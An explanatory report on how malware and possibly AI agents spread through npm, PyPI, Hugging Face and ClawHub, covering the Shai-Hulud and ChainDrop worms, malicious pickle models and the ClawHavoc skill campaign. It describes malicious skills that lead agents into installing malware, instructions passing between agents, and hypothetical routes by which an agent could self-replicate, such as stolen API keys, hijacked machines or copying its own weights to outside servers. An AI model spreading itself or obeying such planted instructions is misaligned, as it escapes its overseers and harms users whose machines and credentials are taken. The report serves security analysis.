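# Self-propagating AI agents on open model and code hubs: spread, persistence, competition and control

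## What counts as a self-propagating agent population on a hub?

A self-propagating population of AI agents is a group of running AI systems that sets up more running systems able to do the same, without a person directing each addition. An agent is an AI model that runs with tools, such as a command line or an email account, and has some freedom to choose its next actions. Such a population would need computers to run on and ways to reach them, and public hubs might supply both. A hub is a site where people publish code, packages, models or agent skills for others to download. Anything published there, called an artifact here, may end up running on a stranger's machine.

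Criminals have uploaded malicious artifacts to hubs for years. Worms, malicious programs that copy themselves to new places without a person directing each copy, have also spread through hubs. Whether agents could spread this way, and keep spreading, is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a self-propagating population.

### The hubs and who may publish on them

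npm, by its own account the world's largest software registry, holds packages written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. A registry is a hub that serves installable packages by name and version. A developer types a name, and an installer fetches that package along with the other packages it depends on. PyPI, the Python Package Index, does the same job for Python, the language of most machine-learning work. Its support specialist, Maria (2026), in *Dispatch from PyPI Land*, put it at over a million users and over 700,000 projects. PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files in 2025 alone, which comes to over 10,000 a day.

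GitHub stores whole projects in repositories, folders that keep a history of every change. The heise online article *GitHub* reports company figures of more than 180 million users and 630 million projects for October 2025. GitHub also runs npm and an automated build service, GitHub Actions, which many projects use to test their code and send finished packages to a registry.

Hugging Face is the equivalent for AI. Its *Hub documentation* lists over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million small applications. The number of models is growing quickly. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports around 2.1 million in January 2026.

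ClawHub, which is more specialised, is the public registry of plugins and agent skills for OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. A skill is a bundle of instructions and code that an agent loads to perform a task.

Publishing on these hubs takes little more than an account. For direct publishing, npm requires either two-factor authentication (a login with a second proof of identity) or a special access token, according to its *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages*. The token is a stored string of characters that lets software publish with no human present. Any token or login that allows publishing is a publishing credential, and a thief who copies one can release new versions of the packages it covers. GitHub plans to end direct publishing with tokens that skip the second proof around January 2027, according to its *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*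 (2026).

Anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old can upload to ClawHub, according to OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* also describes automated checks on published releases and moderators who can hide content and ban accounts.

### Why a download can run someone else's code

Installing a package can run code from it before the developer uses it. Until 2026, the npm installer automatically ran any setup scripts that package authors had included, including those in indirect dependencies, which the developer may never have heard of. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced the end of this default, and since version 12 came out in July, such scripts run only if the project explicitly allows them. A package's code still runs when the developer uses it, though, and anyone who installs a package presumably means to use it.

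Python has a similar split. Some packages arrive as source code that the installer must build on the user's machine, and the build runs code the author controls with the user's own permissions, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains. Other packages arrive ready-built, and the installer only unpacks them. Setuptools' *Drawbacks of installing source distributions (sdist) and how to improve reproducibility* describes a setting that refuses all source packages. Again, this covers only installation, since a Python program runs a package's code as soon as it imports it.

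With models the surprise is greater, because a model ought to be inert. Its weights are just a very long list of numbers. One trouble lies in the file format. Pickle, a common way of saving Python data and for a long time the default for weights in the PyTorch library, stores a series of instructions for rebuilding the data, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading such a file can run arbitrary code. (Safer formats exist, among them Hugging Face's own safetensors.)

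The other problem is that many legitimate models need custom code. When researchers invent a new kind of internal component, the standard software doesn't support it, so they ship Python files along with the weights. To use the model, the user has to turn on a setting that trusts the author's code, which can then do anything the user can do. Siddiq and colleagues illustrate this with DeepSeek-R1, a well-known and legitimate model. They examined around 45,000 repositories containing custom code across five model hubs, so a rule against ever trusting such code would block many legitimate models.

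*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a folder with one required file of plain-language instructions, plus optional scripts. The agent reads the instructions when it judges the skill relevant, and may then run the scripts. It sees a script's output but may not see its source. In the design the paper describes, the user approves a skill once, and the approval still applies in later sessions, even if the skill's content changes. How much damage a skill can do depends on the software around the agent, since one product may run it in an isolated environment and another may run it with the user's full local privileges.

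Li and colleagues also report that the major skill marketplaces do not require a security review before publication. ClawHub's automated checks are consistent with this finding because they scan releases that are already published.

### Four cases that look alike

A headline about malicious code "spreading" on a hub could refer to any of four quite different processes.

The simplest case is a seeded campaign, in which a human operator uploads malicious artifacts and waits for people to install them. Li and colleagues cite a coordinated campaign of February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one large marketplace and delivered credential-stealing code. The artifacts get copied, often very widely, but only because users download them. The operator decides what to upload next, and if the operator loses interest, no new malicious artifacts appear.

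A worm with fixed code needs no such person after its release. In GitHub's general account of recent attacks on open-source projects, malware collects credentials from one project, and the attackers use them to push it into others. A worm such as Shai-Hulud, which struck npm in 2025, automates that process. Such a worm is a program that follows rules its author wrote in advance, wherever it lands, so one whose rules fit npm cannot work out how to attack something else.

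Instructions can also spread from one agent to another as copied text. An agent reads an email, a document or a shared note containing instructions, follows them, and writes them into something that other agents will read. Whether a receiving agent follows them depends on its model. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, distinguishes text in a single session, which normally disappears when the session ends, from text that reaches an agent's stored memory or startup files, which comes back every time. In both cases the number of running agents stays the same, because their owners had already started them for some ordinary purpose.

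The last case is an agent that sets up further working agents. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, list several ways this might happen: an agent could use stolen keys to a company's paid model service, run a freely downloadable model on hijacked computers, or copy its own weights to an outside server. The agent may therefore copy an entire model or little more than a set of instructions and tools, since a second agent using a stolen key can call the same hosted model as the first. The existing agent's model chooses the steps as it goes and might try another method when one fails. This flexibility is the main reason to treat the case separately from a fixed-code worm.

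These processes can combine. For example, a seeded skill might carry instructions that then pass between agents. But Matsuoka points out that malicious code can spread with no AI model involved, and that a single popular release can reach a great many agents without any of them infecting another. He also cautions that separate incidents, each showing one link of a chain, are not evidence that the whole chain has occurred. He studies a chain in which a dormant instruction is planted across many agents and later triggered to cause large-scale destruction. In public evidence up to 5 August 2026, he found real incidents of several links but none of the whole chain.

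### What Crawley and Tanaka count as a unit

To tell whether a population is growing, we need to know what counts as a member. Crawley and Tanaka, physicists of AI at Harvard and NTT Research, define an AI population as a set of active AI systems and call each member a unit. They count units as "active AI systems, not as machines, processes, or API calls" (an API call is a single request to a model over the network). A new unit joins when an AI system, whether newly started or already running, begins to take part and, most importantly, can contribute to later attempts to add units.

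If a thousand people download a malicious model, the agent population does not grow. It still does not grow if six hundred of them load the model and its hidden code steals their passwords. It grows by three if, on three of those machines, the code starts a working agent that has the tools it needs and can help to set up or recruit others. If one of these agents hands out tasks to five subagents, the count stays at three, because Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its internal subagents as one unit when they act as one system. The count also stays at three if one of the agents restarts or moves to another server.

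The reasons for counting this way come partly from older work on botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under common control. Botnet models distinguish machines that have only been broken into from those that have connected to the network and can serve it. Tests of self-replication in AI likewise check whether a newly established system can repeat the replication task. Copies that can't add further copies don't affect whether growth continues, however many there are. Agent software also often keeps the controller, the place where tasks run and the stored logs separate, so a tally of machines or processes could count one agent several times.

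By this standard, a fixed-code worm adds no units, even if it infects ten thousand packages, because it contains no AI system. Instructions that pass between agents are a less clear-cut case. Crawley and Tanaka count the recruitment of an existing AI system as an addition, so an agent that reads a malicious message becomes a unit if it starts helping to recruit others, but not if it only leaks a file.

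Under this definition, it is not obvious when a subagent stops being part of "one system" if it has its own credentials and can keep running after its controller stops. For anyone trying to measure such a population, the larger difficulty seems to me to be that a hub's logs record downloads, uploads and logins, but not whether any of these led to a working agent.

### Additions, losses and the reproduction number

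Once the unit is defined, an agent population can be counted like any other. It grows when new units appear faster than existing ones stop working. Units stop working when someone detects them and shuts them down, or when they run out of computing budget or lose access to something they depend on. The definition applies to ordinary events on a hub as follows.

| Event | Effect on the number of units |
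|---|---|
| A user downloads a malicious package or model | None, unless a working agent results |
| An agent publishes a package or skill | None yet, though additions may follow |
| A skill draws a running agent into recruiting others | Addition |
| A downloaded model starts work as a new member of the group | Addition |
| The hub removes an artifact or bans an account | Fewer later additions; a loss only if a running unit depended on it |
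| Someone revokes a stolen credential | A loss if a unit cannot run without it; otherwise fewer later additions |
| The hub holds a release back for human approval or a waiting period | Fewer or slower additions, no losses |

Several measures that GitHub introduced in 2026 belong in the lower rows. Optional staged publishing keeps a new npm version out of public view until a maintainer approves it. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, now waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. Both measures affect additions. Faster credential revocation can also affect losses, but only where a unit needs the credential to keep running.

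For a fixed-code worm, one counts infections instead, such as the package versions that carry it. Removing an infected version therefore lowers the worm's count, but it may not lower the count of a group of agents already running elsewhere.

The reproduction number, R, combines additions and losses. It is the average number of new infections or units that each existing one produces before it is removed. If R is 0.8, a hundred units produce eighty, those produce sixty-four, and the line dies out after roughly four hundred additions in all. If R is 1.2, the hundred produce a hundred and twenty, and the tenth generation has over six hundred. How long a unit survives matters as much as its capability. A unit that adds a new one every ten days on average has an R of 0.5 if it lasts five days and an R of 2 if it lasts twenty, even though its capability is the same.

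A seeded campaign has an R of zero if nothing it infects goes on to infect anything else, however many victims it reaches. Matsuoka therefore treats a common release as an outside input and excludes it from the reproduction count. He also gives an invented example of two classes of agents to show how a narrow count can mislead. Each carrier produces, on average, fewer than one new carrier of its own class, so each class looks safe on its own, but the classes infect each other often enough that the total population grows. Something similar could happen between hubs if a credential stolen through a package on one is used to open an account on another. An R above one describes only the early stage of spread and does not indicate how large the population would finally become.

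## How have self-replicating worms spread through package registries?

Fixed-code worms are the best documented of these processes. Since September 2025, a family of worms called Shai-Hulud has repeatedly infected hundreds of npm packages within hours. They show how fast software can spread from one publisher to the next on a real hub, and how long the hub takes to stop it.

### How a stolen credential becomes a new infection

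A developer or an automated build server installs a package that contains the worm, which then searches the machine for stored credentials. If it finds one that allows publishing to npm, it logs in as that developer, adds a copy of itself to the developer's other packages and publishes them as new versions. Anyone who installs one of those versions may be infected in turn. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes this cycle for the first Shai-Hulud worm, and the later worms have spread the same way.

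The cycle is fast partly because npm packages depend heavily on one another, so a worm in one can indirectly reach many others, as GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) explains. Infected versions also look like routine updates, which many projects install automatically.

Build servers also help worms spread, since they install packages constantly and often hold the credentials for publishing them. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, estimated that only 23% of the second Shai-Hulud worm's infections happened on developers' own machines.

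According to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025), the second version of Shai-Hulud could spread without contacting any server run by its author and would infect up to 100 packages with each npm credential it stole. The worm doesn't have to break into npm, because it uses a known maintainer's valid credentials to publish new releases of packages that users already trust.

GitHub warns that an attacker can hold some stolen credentials in reserve and use them to start a new campaign weeks or months later. Something like this probably happened to Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet whose users lost $7 million in December 2025 through a malicious update to its browser extension. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* reports that the company's credentials were among those the worm had leaked in November. Trust Wallet later expressed "high confidence" that the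 two incidents were likely related.

### The waves so far

GitHub received its first report of Shai-Hulud on 14 September 2025. Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack* reports that the security company ReversingLabs traced the earliest infected package to just before 18:00 UTC that day, and gives a running total of 187 confirmed packages. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* reports that the company removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked new uploads that carried known traces of the worm. GitHub credits the block with stopping the spread. This is its assessment of its own work, but the next big wave did not come for about ten weeks.

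That wave, Shai-Hulud 2.0, came to light late on Sunday 23 November. CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before* reported almost 500 infected packages and more than 26,000 exposed GitHub repositories in under 24 hours. The worm created these repositories itself and used them to publish what it had stolen. Datadog Security Labs later counted 796 infected packages, with over 20 million weekly downloads in total.

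In 2026 the waves came closer together. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, recorded two in April. The first used a malicious release under the name of the Bitwarden password manager's command-line tool, and the second hit four packages for developers who work with SAP's business software. On 11 May a wave that began at the TanStack project reached 169 npm packages, in 373 malicious versions, by the end of the day. It also reached some PyPI packages. Someone published the worm's source code the next day, so later worms of the same family may come from different people.

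The biggest burst of the spring followed on 19 May, when an attacker used one maintainer's account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour. On the same day, npm cancelled every publishing token that skipped the second login step, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. On 1 June, another attacker still got malicious versions of at least 32 packages published by using a Red Hat employee's GitHub account.

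ChainDrop, the largest wave of the summer, began on 4 August with the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer. Many JavaScript projects indirectly use keyv, a small storage library. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions infected in under four hours. Microsoft put the total at more than 400 packages from unrelated publishers.

The autumn incidents looked smaller. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that a known version of the worm had appeared in four npm releases in September after a break of 111 days. Antipov (2026) reported in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* that an official Tensorlake package carried the worm in October.

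Between these two came the compromise of MemOS, MemTensor's memory software for AI agents. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) reported on 28 September that a worm had struck npm and PyPI at the same time. The worm ran when a developer used the infected code and did not depend on installation, so npm's new default of blocking setup scripts would not have been enough to stop it. An attacker who holds one publisher's credentials for both registries can infect both at once, so the double infection is not evidence that the worm spread to other publishers' packages.

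An infected package can cross to another registry without any action by the worm. In November 2025, an automated service that copies npm packages into Maven Central, the main Java registry, copied an infected one. Wiz saw no active spread of the worm there.

### Why the counts differ

On 23 September 2025, CISA put the first wave at over 500 packages. The same day, *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, put it at over 180. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure counts versions, since a worm can publish several infected versions of the same package. Briefly's second-hand summary, *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*, is consistent with this, giving 195 packages and over 500 versions. But GitHub, which removed the packages, also reports more than 500 packages, so this explanation is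 not certain.

Coverage of ChainDrop shows the same confusion between versions and packages. The worm republished dozens of old versions of some packages, which is why Likhith's version count is five times the package count. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) counted over 1,300 package versions, but TechRadar's headline, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, gave a similar number as a count of packages.

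Some counts differ even when they use the same units. The security firm Aikido found at least 868 packages and over 1,380 versions, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*. That is about twice as many packages as Likhith found, but far fewer versions. A later cut-off would have raised both numbers, so the two firms must have collected or defined their cases differently.

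Package counts also depend on timing and method. Hackread's *19,000 Repos Hit* gave an early count of 425 packages for Shai-Hulud 2.0. Datadog reached 796 by merging its own findings with other vendors' lists, seven vendors in all. Merging catches packages that any one firm missed, but it also keeps any mistakes in the lists. Hackread also notes that some infected packages lacked the worm's main file, so they presumably could not infect anyone.

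Counting victims is even harder. The figures below all describe Shai-Hulud 2.0. The last comes from another vendor's analysis of the leaked data, Entro Security's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech*.

| Thing counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Infected packages | 796 | Datadog Security Labs |
| Infected package versions | 1,092 | Datadog Security Labs |
| Public repositories of stolen data | over 29,000 | Wiz |
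| Distinct infected machines | over 12,000 | Wiz |
| GitHub accounts that held the stolen data | over 500 | Datadog Security Labs |
| Affected organisations | 1,195 | Entro Security |

Counting repositories overstates the number of victims because one machine could produce several. A build server that installed an infected package ten times might create ten repositories. Counting accounts understates the number, because when the worm found no GitHub login on a machine, it could store the stolen data under an earlier victim's account. The number of machines seems the best measure of infection here, although Wiz had to infer which machines were distinct by using the system information that the worm leaked.

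Weekly downloads, the figure headlines cite most, describe a package's ordinary traffic, most of it from before the worm arrived. They measure even exposure only loosely, because adding up downloads for several packages counts a project more than once if it uses more than one of them. *Опубликованы подробности последствий крупнейшей в 2026 году атаки на открытый код* (Antipov, 2026) gives this reason for not treating ChainDrop's billion-plus monthly downloads as a count of infected computers.

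The keyv package illustrates how large the gap can be. It had about 154 million weekly downloads, but its infected version was current for only about 100 minutes. At an even rate, about 1.5 million downloads would fall in that window. Many of those would have been requests for older, clean versions, and many others would have come from build servers that repeatedly fetch the same package.

At the other extreme, Unit 42 found 453 public repositories that matched ChainDrop's pattern, under five accounts, and detected the worm running in 10 separate environments. These numbers are certainly too low, because a security company sees mainly its own customers, and ChainDrop also sent stolen data to its operator's server, where outsiders can't count it. The true number of infected machines lies between the two extremes, which are very far apart.

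### How the outbreaks grew and shrank

Shai-Hulud 2.0 has the best daily record because it created a public repository each time it stole something. GHArchive, a public archive of GitHub activity, recorded 13,686 of these repositories on 24 November 2025. The archive misses up to half of GitHub activity, and Wiz counted over 25,000 repositories on the first day.

The collapse was just as quick. Datadog's data show the peak early that morning. By 09:30 UTC the analytics company PostHog had deleted its infected packages and cancelled the tokens that published them. The software company Postman finished removing its own at 11:30, and npm removed those of a third project, AsyncAPI, sixteen minutes later. Datadog saw the last new infected package at 18:00. From the next day until 24 December, the archive recorded about 100 to 200 new repositories a day, roughly a hundredth of the peak. (The level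 was less steady than this sounds. Wiz's earlier report describes tens a day in late November and then over 200 in about twelve hours on 1 December.)

The worm had apparently stopped spreading to new packages on the first evening, but an old source kept producing victims for another month. Wiz traced over 90% of these late infections to a single infected code-editor add-on already on developers' machines. After the add-on's maintainers published a clean update on 24 December, new repositories fell to a handful a day within five days. The steady infections during that month therefore probably did not reflect a reproduction number of about one, where each infection causes about one more.

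Much of the early growth also came from two packages, one from Postman and one from AsyncAPI. They caused over 60% of all infections, which explains why removing them had such a large effect. Most infected machines did not spread the worm. Even if each of the 1,092 infected versions had come from a different machine, fewer than one machine in ten would have spread it. The actual share must be lower, because one stolen credential could infect dozens of packages.

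ChainDrop's timeline is more detailed and shows the same unevenness. The running totals below are sums of Likhith's counts for each group of packages, excluding the eleven packages that the attacker first infected through the keyv maintainer's account. The times seem to mark when each group began to appear, so the total at each time may be slightly too high.

| Time on 4 August 2026 (UTC) | Further packages infected by the worm |
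|---|---|
| 09:38 | 1 |
| 10:12 | 2 |
| 10:19 | 44 |
| 10:37 | about 53 |
| 10:39 | about 205 |
| 13:20 | 433 |

The first of these appeared three minutes after the infected keyv. Almost nothing happened for the next half hour. Then the worm obtained credentials covering 42 packages, and twenty minutes later it reached two groups of 78 and 74 packages almost simultaneously. A smooth exponential curve would describe this spread badly, because the size of each jump depends on how many packages the next stolen credential covers. An average reproduction number hides that variation.

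For the same reason, a large burst of packages doesn't necessarily mean rapid spread between people. The 323 packages of 19 May came from one maintainer's account, so they might all belong to a single step in the spread. ChainDrop is better evidence of spread from one victim to the next, since it moved through more than a dozen organisations and used each victim's own credentials to publish.

ChainDrop also spread faster than the response could contain it. A public warning appeared at 10:17, about forty minutes after the first infected release, and npm began removing packages at 10:39. The number of infected packages still doubled over the next two hours and forty minutes. By 18:10 npm had restored safe versions of the eleven original packages, but at least two other packages still offered an infected version by default. The exact end of the outbreak is unclear. Likhith was still warning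 of new cases that evening, and Unit 42 saw traffic between the operator's server and victims on four continents over roughly the next day.

Unit 42's account does not establish what stopped the April waves or the 11 May wave. The token reset on 19 May probably did more to limit future spread than to stop that day's wave, whose main burst had lasted only about an hour.

In the well-documented outbreaks, the decline closely followed the removals. The worms still had plenty of packages left to infect, since npm hosts millions and they had infected hundreds. They might also have slowed down without the removals, because credentials that cover dozens of popular packages are rare, and a worm that has used all the ones within reach may not find another for a long time.

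### Why these worms are not agent populations

The Shai-Hulud worms show that software can spread automatically between publishers who have never met, by using the trust that users already place in each publisher. They are not evidence of a population of reasoning agents, and none of these outbreaks added a unit in Crawley and Tanaka's sense.

Shai-Hulud 2.0 was supposed to save the secrets it found in victims' cloud accounts to a file, but Wiz found that this file was always empty, apparently because of a programming error. The worm repeated the failure on machine after machine, whereas a capable agent might have noticed the empty file and tried something else.

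People adapted the worms between waves. GitHub thought the short interval between the first two versions pointed to an organised adversary who was studying the defences and reworking the worm to get around them. The operators also prepared well ahead. Unit 42 traced ChainDrop's supporting infrastructure to late May 2026, more than two months before the worm appeared on npm. The waves therefore look more like repeated releases by people than like one population surviving undetected, although stolen credentials may well connect some of them.

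ChainDrop targeted AI tools as well as code editors. It planted settings in projects so that they would restart it when a developer opened the project in an editor or began a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent's software served as a trigger, as the editor did, and its model had no part in deciding what the worm would do.

The Shai-Hulud worms also stole keys to AI services, which a population of agents could use. In late December 2025, a month after the main outbreak, Wiz found over 200 leaked keys to services such as OpenAI's and Google's Gemini that still worked. The worms only stole the keys, and running an agent on them would need a program built to do so.

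## What do malicious models and agent skills show about how hubs are abused?

Most attacks on model and skill hubs have been seeded campaigns, in which people upload every malicious artifact themselves, whereas the npm worms spread by themselves. Upload counts alone can make a large campaign look like an outbreak. The best-known campaign, on ClawHub, grew from a handful of skills to several hundred within days.

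### Why some model files can run code

A model file must store the model's weights and may also store its architecture, the sequence of operations that turns an input into an output. Whether loading the file can run an attacker's code depends mainly on how the format handles anything other than plain numbers.

Pickle can save almost any Python object. To rebuild one, the loader has to call whichever functions the file specifies, and the format doesn't restrict these to harmless ones. Safetensors gives up that flexibility and stores only numerical data, so the loader just reads it in.

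A format can store a model's architecture safely if its files can use only predefined operations, as with GGUF and ONNX. Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, also lets an author write a layer in custom Python code and save it with the model. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sorts fifteen formats on this basis.

| Formats | What a file can contain | Can loading run the author's code? |
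|---|---|---|
| Pickle and four relatives | Almost any Python object | Yes |
| Three TensorFlow formats and Keras's HDF5 | A model with custom operations or layers | Sometimes |
| GGUF and ONNX | Weights, plus an architecture built from predefined operations | No known way |
| Safetensors, JSON, MsgPack and NumPy files | Numbers and other simple data | No known way |

A bug in the program that reads a file could still let an attacker in, whatever the format. A safe format also protects only the loading of the weights, so it doesn't protect a user who runs a Python script that the author supplies with them.

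### How common malicious models are

Zhao and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of malicious code on a model hub. For more than three months, they checked a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The copy held 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, and about 55% of the models used pickle or a related format. They found 91 malicious models, of which 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used custom Keras layers. Some of the code gave an outsider control of the user's computer, and some stole passwords or collected information about the system.

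That is about one model in 7,800, or one in 6,300 excluding the 133,058 repositories that contained no model. Some of the 91 were demonstrations by security researchers rather than real attacks, but the count also leaves out any that the team's detection tool missed.

The researchers also found nine malicious datasets. Only 6,578 datasets came with a loading script, a small program that prepares the data and that Hugging Face's software ran by default at the time. About one in 730 of those datasets was malicious, roughly ten times the rate for models.

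One account had published ten of the malicious models. Their code resembled that of an earlier malicious model whose publisher's account no longer existed, and one of the new models had almost the same name as the old one. The same person may have come back, or someone else may have reused the public code, but in either case a person had to upload it again.

The more recent study by Siddiq and colleagues covers the custom Python code that some models need. Such code is rare on the big open hubs, at 1.7% of repositories on Hugging Face, 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.7% on ModelScope. Every model on two small, specialised hubs, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, needs it. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution, but the other four hubs accept uploads without reviewing them first. None of the five isolates custom code from the rest of the user's machine while a model loads.

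Siddiq and colleagues found a lot of careless code but little sign that it was malicious. One of their tools flagged weaknesses in 7.7% of Hugging Face's custom-code repositories and 32% of OpenCSG's, though most of the findings were minor, such as poor error handling. When they searched for known malware signatures, about 7% of the Hugging Face repositories matched at least one. But more than four-fifths of the matches were for a file format used in 3D design, and most of the rest were also poor evidence of malware.

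Careless code can spread widely on a model hub without any malware, because people constantly copy and adapt models. In April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba both released major open models, users created 4,898 repositories with custom code on Hugging Face. Models derived from an original may well inherit its weaknesses.

### Imitation names

An attacker who can't get into a trusted publisher's account can imitate the publisher's name instead. In 2025, researchers compared 1,020,755 Hugging Face models with the hundred most downloaded ones and found 1,574 possible imitations. About 160 of these (10.4%) had suspicious or harmful characteristics. The rest may be innocent, since people who adapt a famous model often keep part of its name. The comparison could not find imitations of models outside the top hundred, so there may be more.

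The same researchers found 625 imitation names among 219,812 datasets. In a sample of these, 42.2% showed signs of deliberate impersonation. They also found 302 imitation names among 127,011 organisations, and about fifteen of these names (4.8%) showed explicit malicious intent.

An attacker can sometimes use a publisher's exact name instead of a misspelled one. Unit 42 found that after a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the old name and publish under it. Projects that still referred to the old model could then download the new owner's version.

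A malicious imitation of a legitimate release can become popular before it is removed. Someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter into a Hugging Face repository with a similar name and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository was among the hub's top trending when the security company identified it on 7 May 2026. Hugging Face then removed it, and Fadilpašić reports in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that other linked repositories were also removed.

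The repository had collected 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought these figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The number of victims is therefore unknown and could be a tiny fraction of the downloads. The inflated figures still helped the attacker by making the repository look popular.

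### ClawHavoc

On skill hubs, malicious uploads have at times made up a much larger share of the total. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw took its present name on 29 January 2026 and gained about 60,000 GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark, in the next four days. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub to 27 January, two days before the renaming.

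Antiy lists three more over the following two days. Then, on 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account.

The skills claimed to offer useful functions, such as tracking cryptocurrency wallets, summarising YouTube videos or connecting an agent to Google's office software. Most came with professional-looking instructions that required the user to install another program first. That program was the malware. On Apple computers, it was a well-known commercial product that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. So the attack often relied on a person, or an agent acting for one, following a plausible setup guide.

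The security company Koi exposed and named the campaign on 1 February. Its researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills then on the hub with his OpenClaw agent and checked the results himself. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 skills, or 12%, were malicious and that 335 of those seemed to belong to one campaign. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, while the hub had grown to over 10,700 skills. Even if all 824 were still online, their share had fallen below 8% because legitimate skills were being added faster.

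ClawHub did not review skills before publication, so the main barrier was its requirement that a publisher's GitHub account be at least a week old. That rule can delay a new attacker, but it doesn't limit what the account does afterwards. One account published 354 skills in a day, so if there was a cap on uploads per account, it was too high to prevent this.

After the disclosure, OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a way to report skills, and ClawHub began hiding any skill reported by at least three users. Antiy considered this necessary but far from sufficient. ClawHub later added automated scanning, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that it had not blocked between February and May. Part of the campaign moved into the comments on ClawHub, according to PolySwarm, a malware-detection company.

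### How many skills, from how many people?

By 5 February Antiy had counted 1,184 malicious skills in ClawHub's history, which has become the usual figure for the campaign. Other researchers reached very different totals. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed only 76 in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Snyk. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 in *MalSkillBench* to test how well detection tools work.

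| Who counted | Malicious skills | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 341 | All skills then on ClawHub |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | Running total as the hub grew |
| Antiy | 1,184 | Skill packages in ClawHub's history, including removed ones |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 76 | Cases confirmed by hand among 3,984 skills |
| Guo and colleagues | 703 | Skills traced from public reports, including removed ones |

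The figure of 76 is low because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to check everything their tools had flagged. They had 534 skills with at least one critical problem, and many more of these could be malicious. But 534 is still less than half of Antiy's 1,184, even though they too worked from a historical copy of ClawHub, dated two days before Antiy's report. They counted each skill once, however many versions it had. Antiy may have counted versions separately, which would explain part of the gap, but its report doesn't show whether it did.

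The counts agree better on who was responsible, with two accounts publishing most of the skills in each. Antiy traced its 1,184 skills to twelve accounts. Two of these had published 677 and 390 skills, or 90% of the total, while five had published only two each. Guo and colleagues found 50 accounts, two of which had published 81% of the skills.

The second figure probably exaggerates the concentration, because Guo and colleagues began with skills that someone had already reported and then looked for others by the same accounts. This finds prolific publishers more easily than people who upload one malicious skill unnoticed. Still, Koi's first audit covered the entire hub and attributed all but six of its 341 cases to one campaign, so the basic pattern does not depend on their method.

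PolySwarm notes that many of the skills contacted the same server, which suggests that some of the twelve accounts were coordinated. It adds that some may have belonged to innocent people whose logins the attackers had stolen. If so, one step of the campaign resembled a worm's, except that a person chose what to publish from each stolen account.

### Uploads followed the operators' effort

The number of known malicious skills in ClawHavoc rose from four on 29 January to 390 two days later. The first four did not produce the other 386, so the reproduction number was zero throughout, even on the day of fastest growth. Someone who knew only the daily totals might mistake ClawHavoc for a very infectious worm.

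Automation lets a few people produce many uploads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues identified at least one party that used a program to generate more than 40 malicious skills on the same pattern. Koi's list includes 17 copies of a Google Workspace skill whose names differ only in a random ending. A user searching for such a skill would have had a good chance of finding one of the copies, and removing any single copy would have barely affected the operator.

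Operators also republished the same skill under new names or from new accounts, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observed. Eight of their 76 confirmed cases were still available when they published their report. Antiy found 60 skills from one account still online on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them, or about 240 each. (Download counts on ClawHub are open to manipulation too, so this is a poor guide to the number of victims.)

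A campaign whose copies come back in this way lasts only as long as someone keeps uploading them. To predict a seeded campaign's next month, it therefore helps most to know how much money it makes and how easily its operators can get new accounts. The number of machines already infected matters much less, unless the malware has stolen logins that the operators can use.

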